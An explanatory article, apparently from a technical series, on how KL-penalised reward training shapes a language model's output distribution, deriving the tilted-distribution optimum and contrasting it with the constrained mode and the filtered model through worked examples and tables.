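# Does alignment training make a model produce the most probable text that meets the constraints?

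## What "the most probable text that meets the constraints" can mean

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns these probabilities from a very large collection of documents in a first stage called pretraining, and can then continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions, decline harmful requests or solve mathematical problems correctly. This later training is loosely called alignment training, and much of it adjusts the model to raise the score, called a reward, that each answer receives. Most recipes add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

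That combination suggests that the finished model writes the most probable text that meets the constraints. Whether this is true depends on which of at least three possible meanings is intended, and these differ even in a toy case with five possible texts.

### Texts and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any text already written after it, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to a marker that ends the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18. The product of hundreds of such probabilities is tiny, so researchers usually add their logarithms instead.

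The model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, though one too large to write out. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible twenty-word translations than atoms in the observable universe.

There are two ways to get an answer from such a distribution. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so an answer with probability 0.18 turns up in 18% of draws. Search means trying to find the single most probable answer, which statisticians call the mode. Taking the most probable token at every step may not find the mode, because the probability of a likely first word can be split among many continuations. In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, this greedy method missed the mode for 73.6% of sentences.

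### Reward training and the KL penalty

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) outlines the classic method. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on average. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with an automatic check that marks each answer right or wrong.

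If average reward were all that counted, the ideal outcome would be a model that gives the top-scoring answer every time. Where several answers tie for the top score, any mixture of them would do equally well. Korbak and colleagues stress that this has nothing to do with a faulty reward. A perfect measure of human preferences would lead to the same place, and a model that can say only one thing in reply to each prompt is usually not what anyone wanted. Hence the penalty. Training tries to maximise

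E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where π is the model in training, y an answer, r(y) its reward, and E the average over answers that π produces. The reference model π0 is a frozen earlier model. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of each text's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q can change its value considerably.

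Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probability one half each, and the trained model always gives the first. With the trained model in first place, as in the penalty above, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. With the reference model in first place, it is infinite, because the trained model gives probability zero to an answer the reference model gives half the time. If the trained model instead always gives an answer to which the reference model assigns one chance in a million, the divergence with the trained model first is 13.8 nats. So the penalty is small for dropping an answer and large for adopting one that is very unlikely under the reference model.

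Researchers call the version with the trained model first the reverse KL, and the other one the forward KL. Usage varies, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Lambert writes in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a KL penalty over the model's own answers is the most popular way to restrain training as of 2026, and that the reverse KL is the usual choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both while training a small model on mathematics and got better results from the reverse KL, probably because the forward KL kept the model's output more varied than is useful in mathematics.

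According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the distribution that reward training aims for depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. The direction of the KL alone does not determine how concentrated that distribution is. Textbooks often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", which is a fair intuition about fitting one distribution to another but a poor guide to the end point of reward training.

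### Probable according to which model?

"Probable" here means probable according to a reference model. Lambert notes that the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, which developers have already trained on examples of prompts with good responses. Sometimes it is a checkpoint from an earlier round of reward training. Some studies use a pretrained base model, whose probabilities roughly reflect how likely a piece of text is to appear on the internet.

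The penalty is usually measured from the instruction-tuned model because reward training usually starts from that model, which already has a style worth keeping. A base model may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page of exam papers would, so measuring the penalty from it would penalize the trained model for behaving like an assistant. When the instruction-tuned model is the reference, the reference probability of a text is the probability that a competent assistant would write it before reward training. The reference model therefore already has some of what people mean by alignment.

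### Three readings of the phrase

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt has five possible answers and an automatic check accepts the first three.

| Answer | Reference probability | Valid? | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | yes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | yes | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.18 | yes | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | no | 0 |

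The two most probable answers, 4 and 5, are invalid. Read literally, "the most probable text that meets the constraints" is answer 2, the valid answer with the highest reference probability. This is the constrained mode. A model that fit this literal description would return answer 2 every time.

The last column shows the filtered model, which is the reference model with the invalid answers removed and the rest rescaled to add up to one. The valid answers have a total reference probability of 0.50 (the valid mass, A), so each one's probability doubles. Their relative odds don't change, so answer 2 is still 2.2 times as probable as answer 1. One can sample from the filtered model without training by drawing from the reference model and discarding answers that fail the check, which here takes two draws per valid answer on average. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues,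 2025) makes this distribution the explicit target of its training method.

The filtered model and the constrained mode use the same reference probabilities and the same check, but they describe different behaviour. The filtered model produces answer 2, the most probable valid answer, only 44% of the time. The other 56% of the time it gives a less probable valid answer, which is not an error.

The tilted distribution is a softer version of the filtered model. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales, so invalid answers become less likely but remain possible. If valid answers get a reward of 1, invalid ones get 0, and β is 1, the total probability of the valid answers rises from 50% to 73%, and invalid answers 4 and 5 share the remaining 27%.

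### What counts as a constraint

Everything so far assumes a hard constraint, which is a check that returns yes or no, such as whether a text avoids a banned word or gives the one right result of a sum. A reward model instead returns a score, perhaps 2.3 for one answer and 1.9 for another, and no point on that scale separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. We can set a threshold at 2.0, but the constrained mode and the filtered model then depend on that choice. The tilted distribution needs no threshold because it works with any score.

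Some requirements also apply only to a model's output as a whole, so no individual text can meet or break them. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the example of a model that should always write about sports and should mention a female character in half of its texts. Writing about sports is a hard constraint, but the requirement of one half is a condition on an average, which a single story about a woman footballer neither satisfies nor violates. The same is true of a ceiling on the average score that a toxicity classifier gives to a model's output. The literal reading fails for these requirements because only a distribution can meet them, so "the most probable text that meets the constraint" refers to nothing. Khalifa and colleagues handle both types in one framework by treating a hard constraint as the extreme case of an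 average. If a yes-or-no feature must average exactly 1, then every text must have it.

### Why the most probable text is not a typical one

The gap between the constrained mode and a sample from the filtered model looks modest with three valid answers. It grows enormously as the text gets longer, for a reason that isn't specific to language.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you flip it 100 times, the most probable sequence is a hundred heads in a row. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but nobody will ever see it, because its probability is roughly 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A run with exactly 60 heads is far more likely than a run of all heads because about 10²⁸ different sequences have 60 heads and only one has a hundred. Around 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

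Long texts behave in a similar way. A typical paragraph has a mildly unlikely word choice every few words, and a paragraph with none is very rare. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) derives a version of this result for language models, showing that their long outputs fall in a "typical set" that makes up a vanishing fraction of all grammatical strings. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely translation models spread their probability. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On sentences similar to the training data, these covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala, on text from outside the training domain, they covered less than 1%, and for more than half of the sentences no translation came up twice.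 Eikema and Aziz argue that when probability is spread this widely, the mode (the single most probable translation) is "essentially arbitrary".

Even after a constraint rules out some texts, the most probable remaining text can be very unlikely. If a request for a short story has astronomically many acceptable responses, the most probable one accounts for almost none of the filtered model's output.

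The most probable text can also be plainly bad. Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search for the most probable translation and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The usual approximate search had hidden this problem because it failed to find those translations. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports something similar in open-ended writing with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A search for high-probability text kept repeating the name of one Mexican university, and a wider search stopped at once without writing anything. Plain sampling often became incoherent in the same tests.

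Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the translation models. Eikema and Aziz blamed the search for the mode, and noted that the empty translation was rare in practice. When it appeared at all among 1,000 samples, it appeared 1.2 times on average. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) then showed that even a flawless model can have a terrible mode. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a tiny fraction of the training examples are one of ten pieces of junk. Each good abstract is so improbable that a piece of junk is the most probable output unless junk makes up less than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data, even though a sampler would almost never produce it.

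In their second example, search does better than sampling. If every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, samples contain ten errors on average, but the mode has none. Only about one sample in 38,000 is free of errors (the paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance of an error in every word). So neither sampling nor search is safe in general, and which does better depends on the type of noise.

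Yoshida and colleagues propose the constrained mode as a remedy, calling it the "conditional mode". When they required translations of a given length, up to 12 tokens, the most probable one was nearly always fluent if the length left room for a full sentence. But a search for the most probable valid text will still find degenerate text if the constraint doesn't exclude it. When Stahlberg and Byrne required only that a translation be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the modes were just above that minimum length.

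These results come from older and smaller models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. They do show that whether the mode is empty depends heavily on the reference model. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts, and found that the mode was an empty answer for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two instruction-tuned descendants of the same model, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. The type of prompt also mattered. The base model's non-empty modes came mostly from factual questions with a single answer, while the tuned models' empty modes came mainly from open-ended requests.

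## The distribution that a KL-regularised reward asks for

The most probable text can be empty or useless, so it matters whether reward training pushes a model towards a single text. For an objective with a KL penalty, a short derivation shows that the optimum is exactly the tilted distribution, which normally spreads its probability over many answers.

### Deriving the optimum

Take one prompt, and write the objective as a sum over all possible answers:

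J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). Writing it that way lets us merge the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the terms π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. They generally don't, so let Z be their total:

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing each term by Z gives the tilted distribution, π*:

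π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now put Z π*(y) in place of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), and take the constant out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the model in training, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. The objective therefore reaches its highest value, β log Z, if and only if the trained model equals the tilted distribution.

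*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form, and *EXACT* (2026) derives the same optimum using calculus. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, lists the conditions: β must be positive, rewards must have an upper bound, and the trained model may give only answers that the reference model can produce.

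The identity also shows that any other model falls short of the best possible value by β times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. In the example with five answers, let valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0, and set β to 1. Then Z is 1.859 and the best possible value is log 1.859, or 0.62.

| Model | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
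| Reference model, unchanged | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Constrained mode (always answer 2) | 1.00 | 1.51 | −0.51 |
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

A model that always gives the most probable valid answer does worse here than the reference model, which has had no reward training. With a smaller β it would do better than the reference model, but never better than the filtered model. It earns the same full reward as the filtered model but diverges more from the reference.

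A different way to see why the optimum spreads out is to look at the penalised reward of a single answer:

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π0(y) )

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on exactly this penalised reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. An answer's penalised reward falls as the model gives that answer more often, so every answer has diminishing returns. At the optimum, all answers have the same penalised reward, so moving probability from one to another gains nothing. In the example, a valid answer has 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. An invalid answer has 0 + 0.62 = 0.62, because the model now gives it less often than the reference model did.

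### Very large and very small penalties

When β is very large, r(y)/β is close to zero for every answer, so exp(r(y)/β) is close to one. The tilted distribution is then almost identical to the reference model's, and training that reached it would barely change the model.

When β is very small, slight differences in reward change the odds between answers enormously. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. Nearly all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward, however improbable they were before. Answers with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, so with a yes-or-no reward the distribution approaches the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero.

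For values in between, the tilted distribution has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference. If another had a higher reward at that divergence, it would also have a higher objective, but the tilted distribution maximises the objective. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue passages from books with positive sentiment, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. Since they knew the reward function, they could estimate this best reward at each KL divergence and plot their trained models against it. Moving further from the reference model raised the reward but made the text less natural.

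### Why the optimum is not a single answer

The KL penalty combines two different incentives, and separating them gives the first formal answer to the title question. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio turns the objective into

J(π) = E[ r(y) + β log π0(y) ] + β H(π)

Here H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, and one that chooses evenly among n answers has an entropy of log n.

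Without the entropy term, the objective would be the average of a fixed score, r(y) + β log π0(y). Always choosing the highest-scoring answer maximises this average, so the optimum would be a single answer (or any mixture of answers that tie for the top score). With a yes-or-no reward and a small enough β, that answer is the constrained mode. For example, at β = 1, answer 2 scores 1 + log 0.22 = −0.51, while the invalid answers 4 and 5 each score −1.39. With a graded reward, the highest-scoring answer would be a compromise between reward and reference probability.

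The entropy term changes the result. At β = 1, the tilted distribution has an average score of −0.92, which is worse than answer 2's −0.51, but its entropy of 1.54 nats brings its total to 0.62. A model that always gives answer 2 has zero entropy, so its total stays at −0.51.

A standard KL penalty rewards both probability under the reference model and variety, with the same weight β, so the optimal model samples from a distribution. "The most probable text that meets the constraints" roughly describes the optimum of a different objective, which rewards reference probability but not variety.

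The answer with the highest r(y) + β log π0(y) is also the mode of the tilted distribution, because log π*(y) is that score divided by β, minus a constant. Searching a perfectly trained model for its most probable output would find this answer, but sampling from the model would usually produce a different one. In the example at β = 1, answer 2 comes up 32% of the time.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) tried both objectives on a network that composes melodies. They wanted it to follow rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from existing tunes. Their simplest method added the logarithm of the probability the original network gave each note to the reward for following the rules. As the algebra predicts, the resulting policy was deterministic and always picked the highest-valued next note. They considered that unsuitable for generating sequences, so they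 added randomness afterwards by sampling each note according to its estimated value. Their other methods used the full KL penalty, so the optimal policy was itself random.

Rewarding entropy without using reference probabilities would fail in a different way. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) points out that if the reference gives every text the same probability, the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus. A fluent sentence and a string of random characters with equal reward would then be equally probable. Since there are vastly more random strings than sentences, the model would write mostly gibberish unless the reward ruled it out.

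### The exchange rate between reward and probability

To compare two answers, a and b, divide one tilted probability by the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π0(a) / π0(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The new log-odds between two answers are their reference log-odds plus their reward gap divided by β. If answer a is 1,000 times less probable than answer b under the reference model, its log-odds against b are −6.9, since the natural log of 1,000 is 6.9. Answer a therefore needs a reward advantage of 6.9β to become as probable as b, which is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.069 at β = 0.01. Each further β of reward multiplies the odds of a over b by about 2.7.

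If two answers have the same reward, the second term is zero and their relative odds don't change. Training to the exact optimum therefore doesn't increase the advantage of the more probable answer. Answer 2 stays 2.2 times as probable as answer 1 at every β.

The table shows the whole example at three values of β.

| Answer | Valid? | Reference model | β = 7.8 | β = 1 | β = 0.455 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
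| 1 | yes | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.146 | 0.18 |
| 2 | yes | 0.22 | 0.234 | 0.322 | 0.396 |
| 3 | yes | 0.18 | 0.191 | 0.263 | 0.324 |
| 4 | no | 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.134 | 0.05 |
| 5 | no | 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.134 | 0.05 |
| All valid answers | | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Answer 2 starts with a log probability log(0.25/0.22), or 0.128 nats, below that of answers 4 and 5. A reward advantage of 1 outweighs that gap once β is below 1/0.128, or about 7.8, and the most probable answer is then a valid one. But at that threshold 47% of the model's samples are still invalid, which is barely an improvement. Someone who looked only at the mode would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the constraint. To get 90% valid answers, β has to fall to 0.455.

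In real text the reference log-odds can be much larger. Suppose two answers are 200 tokens long, and one has a log-probability that is lower by 0.1 nats per token on average. This small difference adds up to 20 nats, so the odds of the less probable answer are about one to 485 million under the reference model. If that answer has a reward advantage of 1, the two become equally probable after training only when β is 0.05.

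At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.4 between the scores of two texts multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 55, whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or an error in the reward model.

### The reference model as a prior

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The rule starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-penalised training is best understood as this kind of update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

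The derivation uses a yes-or-no variable for success and treats exp(r(y)) as the probability of success given answer y. This requires rewards that are never positive, since a probability can't exceed one. For example, suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the reference model's texts on condition that they are inoffensive, which is the tilted distribution at β = 1. If two texts are equally probable under the reference model, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3, the first becomes three times as probable as the second. Z is the chance that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive.

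On this view, reward training is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a more manageable distribution to minimise its KL divergence from the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference generally. It applies the result to whole sequences of states, as when a model acts as an agent over many steps.

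Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian reading as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A model can go wrong because the target was bad or because training didn't reach it, and these problems have different remedies. They also argue that approximating a target distribution explains the success of KL-regularised training better than maximising reward does. Training on reward without the KL penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well.

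That is good evidence that the penalty matters, but it doesn't establish that the reference model has the right amount of variety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that in tasks such as translation, people might care only about the best output. They reply, reasonably, that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor. Still, someone who wants ten different story ideas may want more variety than the reference model has, and someone who asks for the capital of France wants only one answer.

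### Where the idea came from

The mathematics predates large language models and comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a goal. In 2007, Todorov introduced a class of control problems, which Kappen, Gómez and Opper rewrote as the minimisation of a KL divergence in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009). This made finding the best way to steer a system an inference problem, so approximate inference methods could handle cases too complex to compute exactly. They demonstrated this on a block-stacking task and a cooperative game with several agents.

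The same objective appears in neuroscience. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models an agent that is penalised for departing from its default behaviour, with the penalty measured by the KL divergence.

Jaques and colleagues extended this KL control to neural networks that generate sequences, with the pretrained network as the default. They generated melodies and chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. Their method produced a higher share of valid molecules than the original network, and listeners found its melodies more pleasing.

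Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to a pretrained language model with a reward learned from human comparisons. They gave three reasons for it, none explicitly Bayesian: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the model in the range where the reward model is reliable, and in some tasks it is part of what the developers want. For example, when raters judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Their reference model was GPT-2 with its probabilities sharpened to improve the quality of samples, so "probable" in their experiments meant probable under a less varied model than the original.

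Publications from 2026 treat the result as settled. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a text on the theory of deep learning, combines the two traditions by describing the reference model both as a prior over language and as a limit on how far training may move the model. Fan extends the Bayesian reading to RLVR, where only the source of the reward differs. Neither publication treats the formula as a description of finished models. Fan notes that common training algorithms optimise substitutes for the exact objective, and Korbak distinguishes the claim that the optimum is a Bayesian posterior from the much stronger claim that trained models behave like one.

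### Where the Bayesian analogy is loose

Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also admit that it takes the reward model as given, although reward models are imperfect and human raters often disagree. They add that it doesn't yet explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference.

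If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference model. The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. This can only partly explain the measurements by Bai and colleagues, because it compares ideal models at different values of β. They measured one model at successive stages of training, and a partly trained model needn't match the ideal model for any β.

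A deeper problem is that rewards, unlike likelihoods, have no fixed scale. If some evidence is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, Bayes' rule triples the odds, with nothing to adjust. But a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference, because dividing by Z cancels it, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reward is therefore not a likelihood until someone chooses β. Fan accordingly calls exp(r(y)/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* uses a similar parameter, the inverse of β here, to set how strongly a high value counts as evidence that an action was optimal.

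This matters even when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. In the example of the two texts, likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3 give odds of three to one at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each likelihood to the tenth power, so the odds become 59,049 to one. That update would be correct if ten independent judges had each given the same verdict, but the example has only one judge.

Reward models trained on human comparisons start with a natural scale. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four texts and fitted the rewards so that a text scoring 1 more than another was 2.7 times as likely to be the rater's choice. That scale measures how consistently people prefer one text, not how much better it is, so the gap is large if nearly everyone slightly prefers the same text. They then rescaled the rewards so that the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With this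 scaling, β = 0.1 means that one standard deviation of reward is worth 10 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues didn't always keep β fixed, either. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For a given reward and β, the optimum is unique, so unless the reward models also differed, some of those runs can't have reached it. To make runs comparable, they sometimes chose a target divergence, such as 8 nats, and adjusted β during training to hit it. In those runs, the weight of the "evidence" depended on the target they chose.

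## Hard constraints and what they cost

A graded reward has no natural scale, so we can tell little from β alone about the model that training should produce. A yes-or-no check is easier to work with. If valid answers earn 1 and invalid answers 0, the average reward is the share of valid answers, and a few short formulas connect β, that share and the divergence from the reference model. Dymetman works through this case, which is the usual set-up in RLVR.

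### What the reward leaves open

Without a KL penalty, every model that gives only valid answers gets the maximum reward. In the example with five answers, a model that always gives answer 1 gets as much reward as the filtered model. Which of these models training produces depends on the starting model and the particular updates the algorithm makes.

A KL penalty breaks the tie, however small it is. Let q be any model that gives only valid answers. The filtered model gives each valid answer the probability π0(y)/A, so π0(y) is A times that probability. Putting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives

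KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the filtered model. So of all the models that never give an invalid answer, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model. In information geometry, such a closest point is called an I-projection, following work by Imre Csiszár in 1975.

The same identity splits the 1.51-nat penalty for always giving answer 2, the constrained mode, into 0.69 nats that every fully valid model incurs and 0.82 nats for dropping answers 1 and 3. Always giving answer 1 or answer 3 would incur a larger penalty, so the penalty favours the most probable valid answer only if the model has to give the same answer every time.

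The filtered model's advantage can be very small, though. It scores 0.82β higher on the objective than the constrained mode, which at β = 0.001 is less than a thousandth of the reward for one valid answer. Dymetman points out that this gap stays positive as β shrinks, although it approaches zero. Training with a tiny β therefore has the right optimum but only a very weak signal towards it once all the answers are valid. In a small experiment by Dymetman, a model too simple to represent the filtered model gave almost all its probability to a single answer.

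### Approaching the filtered model

For any β above zero, the tilted distribution differs from the filtered model only in that it still gives invalid answers some probability, which tends to zero as β does. Sampling from the tilted distribution and discarding the invalid answers is exactly equivalent to sampling from the filtered model.

The KL divergence also tends to zero, but only in one direction. With the filtered model first, the divergence is log(1/μ), where μ is the share of valid answers under the tilted distribution. It falls from 0.31 nats at β = 1 to 0.11 at β = 0.455, and tends to zero as β decreases. With the filtered model second, the divergence is infinite at every β, because the tilted distribution gives invalid answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none.

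The reverse KL to the filtered model can't serve as a training goal, because it is infinite for any model that gives invalid text a nonzero probability. A language model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning therefore never completely eliminates a text that the model could write before. The reverse KL is infinite both for a reference model that is wrong half the time and for a model that gives one invalid answer in a billion, so it can't be used to measure the improvement from the first to the second. The forward KL, with the filtered model first, is finite for both, and Khalifa and colleagues had already used it as a training goal.

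### The price of a validity rate

Tilting multiplies the odds of a valid answer by exp(1/β). In logarithms, it adds 1/β to the log-odds that the reference model started with:

log( μ / (1 − μ) ) = log( A / (1 − A) ) + 1/β

This can be solved for the β that reaches a given validity rate:

β = 1 / [ log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A) / A ) ]

The divergence from the reference model at that point is

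KL = μ log( μ / A ) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ) / (1 − A) )

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability μ and one that does so with probability A. It is this simple because training to the optimum changes only the split between valid and invalid answers and keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same. No other model with the same validity rate has a smaller divergence.

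If A = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. As μ approaches 1, the divergence rises towards a ceiling of −log A, which is 0.69 nats for A = 0.5. If the reference model gives a valid answer only one time in a million, the ceiling is 13.8 nats.

| Valid mass A | β for 90% valid | KL at 90% valid (nats) | β for 99.9% valid | Ceiling, −log A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
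| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 0.110 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 0.087 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.062 | 12.11 | 0.048 | 13.82 |

Even perfect compliance adds only a finite number of nats, and the final increase in compliance adds few of them. With A = 0.5, going from 99.9% valid to 100% adds only 0.008 nats.

The table also shows that the β needed for a given validity rate varies widely with the reference model. To get 90% valid answers, β has to be about 0.45 if half of the reference model's answers are valid and about 0.23 if one in ten are. If 90% are already valid, no training is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman argues that developers should therefore choose μ, which has the same meaning for every reference model, and calculate β from it. To do this they need A, which they can estimate by running the check on a batch of the reference model's answers.

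The valid mass A differs between prompts as well as models, but a training run normally uses one β for all prompts. Suppose β is 0.1 and training reaches the exact optimum. The model then gives valid answers 99.995% of the time for a prompt with A = 0.5, 99.6% of the time for one with A = 0.01, and only 2.2% of the time for one with A = 0.000001. That last rate is low even though the optimisation has succeeded. For that prompt, the filtered model would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38, so it would score worse than the unchanged reference model. Estimating A for such a prompt would take millions of samples.

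### Violations never reach zero

The validity rate stays below 100% for every β above zero because the formula adds only a finite amount to the log-odds. At a rate of 99.9%, the probability of at least one violation in a thousand independent answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A million answers would contain about a thousand violations.

The exact optimum can make violations very rare, because each increase of 2.3 in 1/β cuts the odds of a violation by a factor of ten. With A = 0.5, a developer who wanted a 99% chance of no violation in a million answers would need a violation rate of about one in a hundred million. This takes a β of 0.054, so β only has to fall to a little over a third of the value that gives 99.9% compliance.

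But these figures assume that training reaches the optimum and that every prompt has the same valid mass. If the reference model nearly always gives an invalid answer to a particular prompt, the trained model is much more likely than average to give one as well, and a user who finds that prompt can send it as often as they like.

### Limiting the average cost

So far validity has been the only aim, but developers usually want an assistant that is as helpful as possible within a constraint, such as not causing harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate model for each of these two demands. Raters compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmfulness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero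 and harmless ones below zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. To enforce the limit, they multiplied the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracted the result from the reward. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is within the limit.

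If the objective also has a KL penalty, its optimum is again a tilted distribution, with r − wc in place of r, where c is the cost and w is the final multiplier. A cost limit of this kind therefore makes high-cost answers less probable without removing any.

For a yes-or-no constraint, the multiplier automatically does what Dymetman recommends. Suppose an invalid answer counts as 1 violation and a valid one as 0, there is no other reward, and the average may be at most 0.1, which means a target of μ = 0.9. If A is 0.5, the multiplier settles where w/β is 2.2, whatever β is. With a limit of zero, it would never settle, because no finite multiplier eliminates all violations.

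Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding prompts that had provoked harmful answers in earlier rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same optimum, so the adjustable multiplier must have done better either because it changed during training or because none of the seven weights matched the right value.

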